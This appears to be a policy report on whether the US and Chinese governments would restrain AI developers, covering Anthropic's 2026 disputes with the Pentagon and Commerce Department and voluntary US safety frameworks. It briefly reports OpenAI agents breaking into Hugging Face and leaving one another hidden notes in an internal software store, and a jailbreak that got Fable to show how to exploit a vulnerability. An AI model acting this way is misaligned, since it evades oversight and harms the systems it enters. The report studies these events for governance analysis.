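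Alibaba's position has changed greatly since 2020. It now develops Qwen, a family of openly published models that people have downloaded more than 600 million times, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng. According to The Wire China, it has also invested in the AI developers Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, partly by giving them cloud computing credit. Another crackdown on Alibaba could therefore disrupt several of the country's leading developers. The state could also order Alibaba to stop work on Qwen, but it could not recover the copies people have already downloaded.

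### The Qiushi essay and the planned law

Official language about AI became much more alarmed in the second half of 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a commentary on who would take the blame if AI escaped control. It called loss of control a real risk and urged leading companies to be prudent, but it blamed the incident on America's preference for markets over safety, criticised Europe for regulating too strictly, and ruled out refusing to develop AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026).

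On 16 November, the journal published 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems might develop goals that conflicted with human expectations and even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

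In the decision rule's terms, a party journal had publicly accepted that H could be as large as human extinction and that p was not zero. The essay's recommendations were much milder than its diagnosis. 青原 called for safety red lines, without defining them, and for AI to remain under human control at all times. 青原 also asked governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, objected to export controls, and proposed that countries begin with uncontroversial projects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, but did not call for slower development. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

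Legislation is moving in the same direction. China had no national AI law when Wang Ruomeng, an official of the country's economic planning agency, said on 3 November that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one. The plan includes safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Ifeng reports that developers will have to manage risks more closely and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. They will also get transition periods, compliance guidance, and "sandboxes" for testing products under looser rules.

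The choice of agency may affect the law, because an agency responsible for economic planning has reason to care about growth. This one has been promoting the industry it proposes to regulate. When its spokesman promised in July to speed up the law, he also praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing models with around a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model (IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site). A duty to report incidents would still be valuable, because in 2020 the leaders lacked reliable information about the companies until a crisis was near. Prompt reports could let them act earlier and less drastically.

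On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting gave little more detail. Neither Trump nor Bessent described a limit on training.

So far, events have only partly fit Zhang's prediction. The serious incident of 2026 happened at an American company, and China responded with warnings and a plan for a law rather than a sudden campaign. A similar incident at DeepSeek or Alibaba would be a much better test.

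### Telling discipline from a slowdown

An order against one Chinese developer would be weak evidence that Beijing was willing to slow the country's AI development. American export controls have made chips scarce in China, so competitors would want any that the developer had to give up. Suppose four developers each train models on 25 units of computing power. If the government stops one and gives its chips to the others, the country still has 100 units in use, perhaps with better coordination. If it limits all four to 15 units each, the total falls to 60. The total computing power in use is therefore a better guide to Beijing's intentions than the severity of any one punishment.

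| Measure | Who it covered | Effect on China's frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping Ant's share sale, 2020 | One company | None directly |
| Tutoring rules, 2021 | A whole industry | None |
| Limits on buying Nvidia chips | Developers that want the chips | Probably slower for now, to help Chinese chipmakers |
| Travel limits and the Manus order | Some researchers and one company | Keep talent and technology in China |
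| AI law planned in 2026 | Developers in general | Unclear until officials set its limits |

The reason for a restriction also affects how long it lasts and which companies it covers. Beijing might cap training runs to save electricity or chips, then lift the cap as soon as supplies improved. A cap meant to reduce danger would stay until developers could show that their models were safe, even if growth weakened or an American company released a better model. It would also have to apply to companies that the government favours, including DeepSeek, in which a state fund has been negotiating a stake.

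Research on self-improving AI would provide an early test of whether the Chinese government will act against its leading developers. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI a very plain idea. The Qiushi essay described this path as a possible threat to human survival. A government that took that warning seriously would have to restrict such research at every leading developer.

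## What the United States did to Anthropic in 2026

China has punished its technology companies over lending, data and tutoring, but not over the danger of a frontier model. The American government acted over such a danger in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. A few months earlier, the government had tried to drive Anthropic out of government work for almost the opposite reason, because the company thought its models were too unreliable for some potential military uses.

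### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding to.

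That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address what AI could do in surveillance.

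On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had other suppliers. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats relied on contradictory claims about Claude, that it was too dangerous for the department to keep and that the department could not do without it.

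Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. His formal decision on 3 March was narrower, excluding Anthropic from national security systems. It relied on a law that Congress wrote to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage the military. No American business had received this designation before.

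The department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Michael later said that the approval role referred to Anthropic's suggestion that officials could call the company when they wanted an exception to its limits. According to Amodei, Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and objected only to two uses that current models could not safely perform or that would undermine democratic values.

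A government that punishes a developer for being too cautious shows that it is willing to hurt the developer, but not that it would also punish the developer for being too reckless.

### Six months to stop using Claude

When Trump announced the ban, he wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it". In the same post, he gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase out Claude and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

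Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude much sooner than the Pentagon. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon had built Claude into classified work and was in the middle of active military operations. Its leaders were leaving Claude in place for half a year, so either they did not really believe that Anthropic might sabotage them or they could not manage without Claude sooner. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction between the alleged sabotage risk and the continued use of Claude in court, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

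Other evidence suggests they still wanted the product. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and news reports soon said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were using it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos against adversaries while the company and the Pentagon fought in court.

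The phase-out gives a rough idea of how much harder it can be to stop a model when an agency itself relies on it. The Pentagon had other suppliers and had said it feared sabotage, and the president wanted Claude gone, but it still allowed itself 180 days to phase Claude out.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
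|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the label and Trump's ban on federal use |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the label under the other law |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Found the label and both bans unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the label under the other law, by 2 votes to 1 |

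CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* describes the March ruling in California as an early win for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. By August the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

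The appeals court in Washington gave the department far more latitude. Its majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and that weighing the dangers of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, the two judges in the majority had suggested that an unpredictable model and a distrusted supplier might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

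Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. As long as both existing decisions stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems but cannot forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

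When the Washington judges refused to suspend the label in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The harm from a halt to all frontier development would not be contained, so a government could not count on the same reasoning to defend such a halt.

### From Amazon's finding to the withdrawal

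Relations had improved by the spring. Anthropic worked with security agencies on who should have access to Mythos, and the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign. Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China, and Anthropic ended its access at their request. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the additions damaged trust and that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls.

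On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one.

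Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's.

The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. In several calls that followed, the company argued that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according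 to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, it had taken both models offline for everyone.

The two sides describe that Friday differently. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it did not take the request seriously. Another complaint was that staff had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat, said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and said the first call included no details beyond the demand to withdraw Fable.

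Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and believed there had been a misunderstanding. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Trump then met Amodei at the G7 summit in France. When Axios asked whether he considered Anthropic a national security threat, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe". He did not rule out using the Defense Production Act against the company, saying he had "the power to use a lot of things" but might not need to.

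*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei reduced the friction by leaving much of the negotiating to a co-founder, Tom Brown. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the model, since Fable was open to the public.

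Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller list of the company's promises to officials: earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of these promises continued work Anthropic was already doing, and none of them limits what it may train.

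### How serious the finding was

Anthropic tested Amazon's finding on other models. Several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. But officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities.

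Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but it published specific results that others could check. It also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, e in the decision rule was close to zero for this technique, because an attacker could have used another model.

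Officials may have cared less about those particular vulnerabilities than about what else a determined user might unlock. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of dangerous requests. On that view, a small breach three days after release was a sign that a broader one could follow, and withdrawing the model would delay it. But the same reasoning applied to other developers, as Jassy had told Bessent. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but the government did not apply it that widely.

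### Doubtful law that worked anyway

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that officials had never used the second provision to restrict all foreign persons worldwide. The department also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department the power to control remote use, which Lutnick assumed he already had.

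A person who sends Fable a question never receives the model itself. The department might argue that a foreign developer can train its own model on Fable's replies, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court, because existing rules do not treat the mere possibility of a technology transfer as a release. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, thought Lutnick's letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary use of the models at all.

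An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

Weak legal authority hardly hindered the government. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and obeyed within hours, whereas its suits against the Pentagon took more than five months to reach a final judgment in either court. An official who needs a company to stop for a few weeks can therefore act first and argue about the law afterwards. A halt lasting years would give judges time to rule and more companies reason to sue.

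### Hostility to the company

The administration disliked Anthropic well before June. Sacks had called it "woke", and in October 2025 he accused it of scaring people to capture its regulators. Lin's later judgment about the Pentagon dispute shows that parts of the government were willing to use security powers to punish Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says it is unclear why the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic's models, and notes speculation that the Pentagon dispute was the reason.

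There is also evidence of a real security concern. The warning came from Amazon, an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and the NSA had wanted controls before Amazon's report. During the talks, Sacks wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and thought the problem "should be easily resolved". Within two weeks, officials had also persuaded OpenAI, whose chief executive was on much better terms with Trump, to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

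Hostility probably affected how the government acted more than whether it acted. The government made a request of OpenAI, but it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and threatened prosecution. Even that difference could have arisen without hostility, because Anthropic had already released its model to the public and OpenAI had not. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had said Fable's release would be the first test of its new policy on AI security. Officials who wanted that policy to work had a reason to be firm with whichever company tested it first.

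### Why the order ended

Lutnick's explanation was that Anthropic had dealt with the risks. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

But officials had reportedly begun by insisting on safeguards that nobody could get round. Anthropic and many outside experts said no developer could provide them, and the government settled for much less. Perhaps the talks convinced officials that their original demand was impossible. The order had also caused them trouble abroad. The European Union had lost access to Mythos days after gaining it, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used the episode to warn against relying on a single supplier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's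 Anthropic crackdown*. Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competitors, but The Next Web notes that this was their interpretation and that no official gave it as the reason.

Anthropic had its own reasons to compromise. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and few investors would welcome the risk that the government might switch off its models again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

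### Why the usual reluctance did not stop the government

Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so the June order disproves any simple claim that an AI developer can become too valuable for its government to act against. But most of the considerations that normally make a government hesitate were weak in this case, and one favoured action.

Competition with China was a reason to issue the order, because officials wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool away from foreign governments. Withdrawing the models did not slow American research, and the policy writer Anton Leicht told Axios that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to give the administration second thoughts. Trump was more wary of going further, and said he did not want to shut Anthropic down, because the United States was beating China "by a lot".

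He had shown the same caution about rules for the whole industry. In the spring he delayed a plan for developers to report advanced models voluntarily, saying that he did not want to threaten America's lead. The weaker order he signed on 2 June expressly barred mandatory licensing. Ten days later his commerce secretary required one company to obtain a licence. Fear of China had weakened the voluntary plan for the industry, but it did not stop the administration from imposing a compulsory measure on a single developer.

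The economic cost was also low. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, its competitors kept operating, no data centre closed, and no lender lost its collateral. Even if the two withdrawn models had brought in a third of the company's revenue, 18 days without them would have cost about $740 million, less than a thousandth of its valuation. The real loss was probably smaller, since many customers could go back to the models they had used a few days before.

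Anthropic also lacked the protection of a national champion. The Pentagon's slow phase-out had shown that the company was important to the government, but senior officials had not staked their reputations on it. When Lutnick relaxed the order, he restored Mythos first to American agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure. This relieved the government of much of the order's burden while foreign users were still waiting for access.

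Unlike Boeing with the 737 MAX, Anthropic could not control what officials knew. In June they got their information from Amazon, which had its own skilled researchers and access to the model. Trump described Amazon as "a competitor and a part owner" that had turned Anthropic in. Officials could therefore discount Anthropic's assurances, rightly or wrongly.

The administration risked little politically by confronting a company it had already attacked in public. Some members of Congress did object. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked what the action meant for the wider industry and for American competitiveness. Those questions would carry more weight if the government tried to restrain every developer.

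The government also relied on Anthropic to carry out the order. It did not cut off chips, electricity or network connections, and did not need to, because a company with staff, assets and a planned share sale will usually obey a letter. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would not obey one. Officials feared that people would misuse the models, so they restricted who could use them. Anthropic could keep both models on its own computers and continue training their successors. The order affected research mainly by barring the company's foreign employees from the models, and Lutnick lifted that restriction for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

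## Delay and the choice of weaker measures

The order that took Anthropic's models offline was unusually blunt. For most of 2026, the American government asked its AI developers to share models, sign commitments and hire auditors, and put off deciding whether to compel them. It neither stopped the developers nor openly declined to. Reluctant governments often act this way, because an official who dislikes the consequences of a strong measure can usually announce a weaker one instead.

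### How a refusal turns into a milder measure

Delay often starts when officials ask for more evidence. Evidence about AI danger is always incomplete, so the request sounds reasonable each time. Government bodies then disagree about what to do with the evidence they have. A security agency may want compulsory tests, while an economic adviser may want none. If each can block the other, they tend to settle for whatever neither opposes strongly enough to veto.

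The political scientist R. Kent Weaver explained in "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986) why politicians may be content with weaker measures. Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit. They keep awkward choices off the agenda, pass them to someone else, or share responsibility so widely that nobody stands out. A voluntary commitment by an AI developer also protects them from blame. Officials can say that the company broke its promise if a model causes harm, or that nobody forced it to slow down if it falls behind a foreign rival. Setting a review date lets them reject a stronger measure "for now".

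A weak measure can also make a strong one less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials who do nothing before an AI disaster would suffer 100 units of blame. A halt would prevent 60% of disasters, but its economic cost would bring officials 8 units of blame whether or not a disaster occurred. If p is the probability of disaster without a halt, expected blame is 100p for doing nothing and 8 + 40p for a halt, so officials prefer a halt once p exceeds about 13%. Now add a voluntary accord that prevents no disasters but lets officials say they tried. It brings them 0.5 units of blame and reduces the blame after a disaster to 60, so expected blame is 0.5 + 60p. Officials now prefer a halt only if p exceeds 37.5%.

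Real officials also want to prevent disasters, and a real accord might prevent some. But the example shows why it is not enough to ask whether a weak measure is better than nothing.

### The narrowed order of 2 June

On 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on advanced AI because he feared it would weaken America's lead. He signed a different version 12 days later. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the cancelled text as stricter. Newsday (2026), however, reports that the cancelled text also relied on voluntary cooperation and that it was unclear how much had changed. Some of those involved wanted compulsory testing. According to Axios, David Sacks secured a voluntary system and a shorter testing period. He and Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, also pushed for wording against compulsory licences.

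Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their cybersecurity abilities. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order sets deadlines for federal agencies but places no obligations on developers. It cannot stop training, and it can delay a release only if the developer agrees. Because the test measures only cybersecurity abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be covered only if it was also good at hacking.

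The licensing clause provides only that nothing in its section authorises a compulsory licence, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence from Anthropic under export law ten days later without contradicting the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary system could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, by contrast, told reporters that the policy could give the government enough discretion to use it as a weapon against companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

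### A request that OpenAI could hardly refuse

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI then scheduled the general launch for 9 July, after technical testing and talks with officials.

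The request had no legal force and covered only the model's release, so OpenAI could keep training the model and using it internally. But the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had reason to expect a harsher measure if it refused. Officials got a delay of about two weeks without having to defend an order in court.

The weaker measures also let the administration avoid responsibility for the outcome. When the restrictions ended, a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company needed no permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). If GPT-5.6 had then helped someone carry out an attack, the government could have said that it never approved the model.

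The practice continued after GPT-5.6. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report from mid-July that the government was choosing which organisations could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House still called participation voluntary. A government that can control access without a law has less need to pass one, but it can also end the practice as easily as it began it.

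### Rules that few people could read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary system, and they finished on time. On 3 August they announced that the system was finished but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people who attended briefings. The framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it defines neither condition clearly. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Various officials carry out the review, with no single office in charge, so it would be hard to say afterwards who had missed a danger.

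The framework goes further than the order by requiring the developer, while the government reviews a model, to keep it in a highly secure environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. This could restrict the model's use inside the company for up to 30 days, a restriction that matters most for loss of control. But officials asked for models as close to release as possible. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software store. A review shortly before release could come months after behaviour like that.

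Nobody outside the process could say how the government would enforce any of this. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks, who said enforcement depended on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". That gives officials some influence over American developers, though this influence varies with how much each company needs from the government.

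Keeping the threshold for hacking ability secret is defensible, since publishing it might help someone design a model to stay just below it. But the order had classified only the test and the threshold, and keeping the rest private also meant that nobody could show officials had failed to follow their own procedure. Critics with quite different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook that only companies could read would not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called it "de facto licensing". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covered.

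### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting a slowdown and five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

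*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

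The accord therefore covers training, which the June order did not. But it sets no level of danger at which training must stop, and only the company could decide to stop. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises, but Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

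The accord closely fits Weaver's theory. The president could point to a response, the companies were responsible for safety, and no one company stood out because its rivals had signed the same text. It was not clear whether the accord was a first step or the whole policy. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks, who advised Trump and had not signed it, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

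### A task force and five deadlines

In October Trump set up a task force on AI, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to finish its work, until around 12 February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force immediately commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, to cover cybersecurity, biological threats, and the control of models. By then the government had been suspending, delaying and reviewing models over cybersecurity for four months, so it had already found the evidence on that subject, at least, good enough to act on.

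The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. The companies agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

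These dates make failure easier to see, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor, but they don't increase the consequences of failing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on the last permitted day could also wait a month for minimum standards to check the company against. Wirecard had outside auditors for years before its fraud was exposed, so hiring one is a modest test of safety.

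### Preparation or postponement?

Weaker measures arguably prepare the government to take stronger ones. Officials who test models every few months learn what normal results look like, and a company that already logs access to its models can answer questions quickly in an emergency. Voluntary practices can also become law. Several developers published safety plans before California's SB 53 required them, so legislators had a working example to copy and companies had less to object to. Voluntary measures are also quick. The government restricted GPT-5.6 within days, while Congress could not agree on any bill.

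The record since 2023 is less encouraging, because a new administration can discard what the previous one built. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June order resemble those in President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed the June order, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" a need to redo what it had dismantled. Preparation also helps only if officials are willing to use it. The accord does not require auditors to report to the government, so what they learn might stay inside the companies.

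Development continued in the meantime, and acting later is less effective. In the earlier example, acting at first averts 60% of the harm, and that share falls by a tenth each month. The last of the January deadlines comes eight months after the June order, by which time the share would be about 26%. With costs at 65 and the harm at 2,000, officials who put the danger at 10% should have acted in June but should not act in January unless they have learned enough to raise their estimate above about 12.6%. The figures are invented, but the comparison applies to any voluntary measure that officials defend as preparation.

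Over these months the measures grew more specific, from an invitation to share models to promises, with dates attached, about auditors and boards. But none gave the government a new power to stop a developer. The preparation argument would look stronger if officials received the audits and said in advance what result would lead them to intervene.

### How long governments waited

Delay is easier to recognise once it has ended. The table shows the number of days from a public warning to the step that settled the matter in four cases. The last column uses another reasonable starting date.

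| Case | Public warning | Decisive step | Days | From another starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | 30 January 2019: report of forged contracts | 25 June 2020: insolvency | 512 | About 1,900, from the Financial Times' first articles in April 2015 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018: first crash | 13 March 2019: American grounding | 135 | 3, from the second crash |
| Ant Group | 24 October 2020: Jack Ma's speech | 3 November 2020: share sale suspended | 10 | 1, from the draft lending rules |
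| Anthropic's models | April 2026: Mythos announced | 12 June 2026: licence order | About 60 | 1, from Amazon's call to Bessent |

Each starting date is a judgement. The count starts for Wirecard at the first specific public allegation of forgery, and for Boeing at the first crash, although officials did not yet know its full cause. There was no clear public warning about Ant, so its count starts with the speech that provoked the leaders, although the speech insulted them and gave no evidence of danger. Newsday reports that the announcement of Mythos alarmed officials enough for Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, to call an urgent meeting with bank executives. But Anthropic later withdrew newer models, not Mythos, and Amazon's warning about those models was private.

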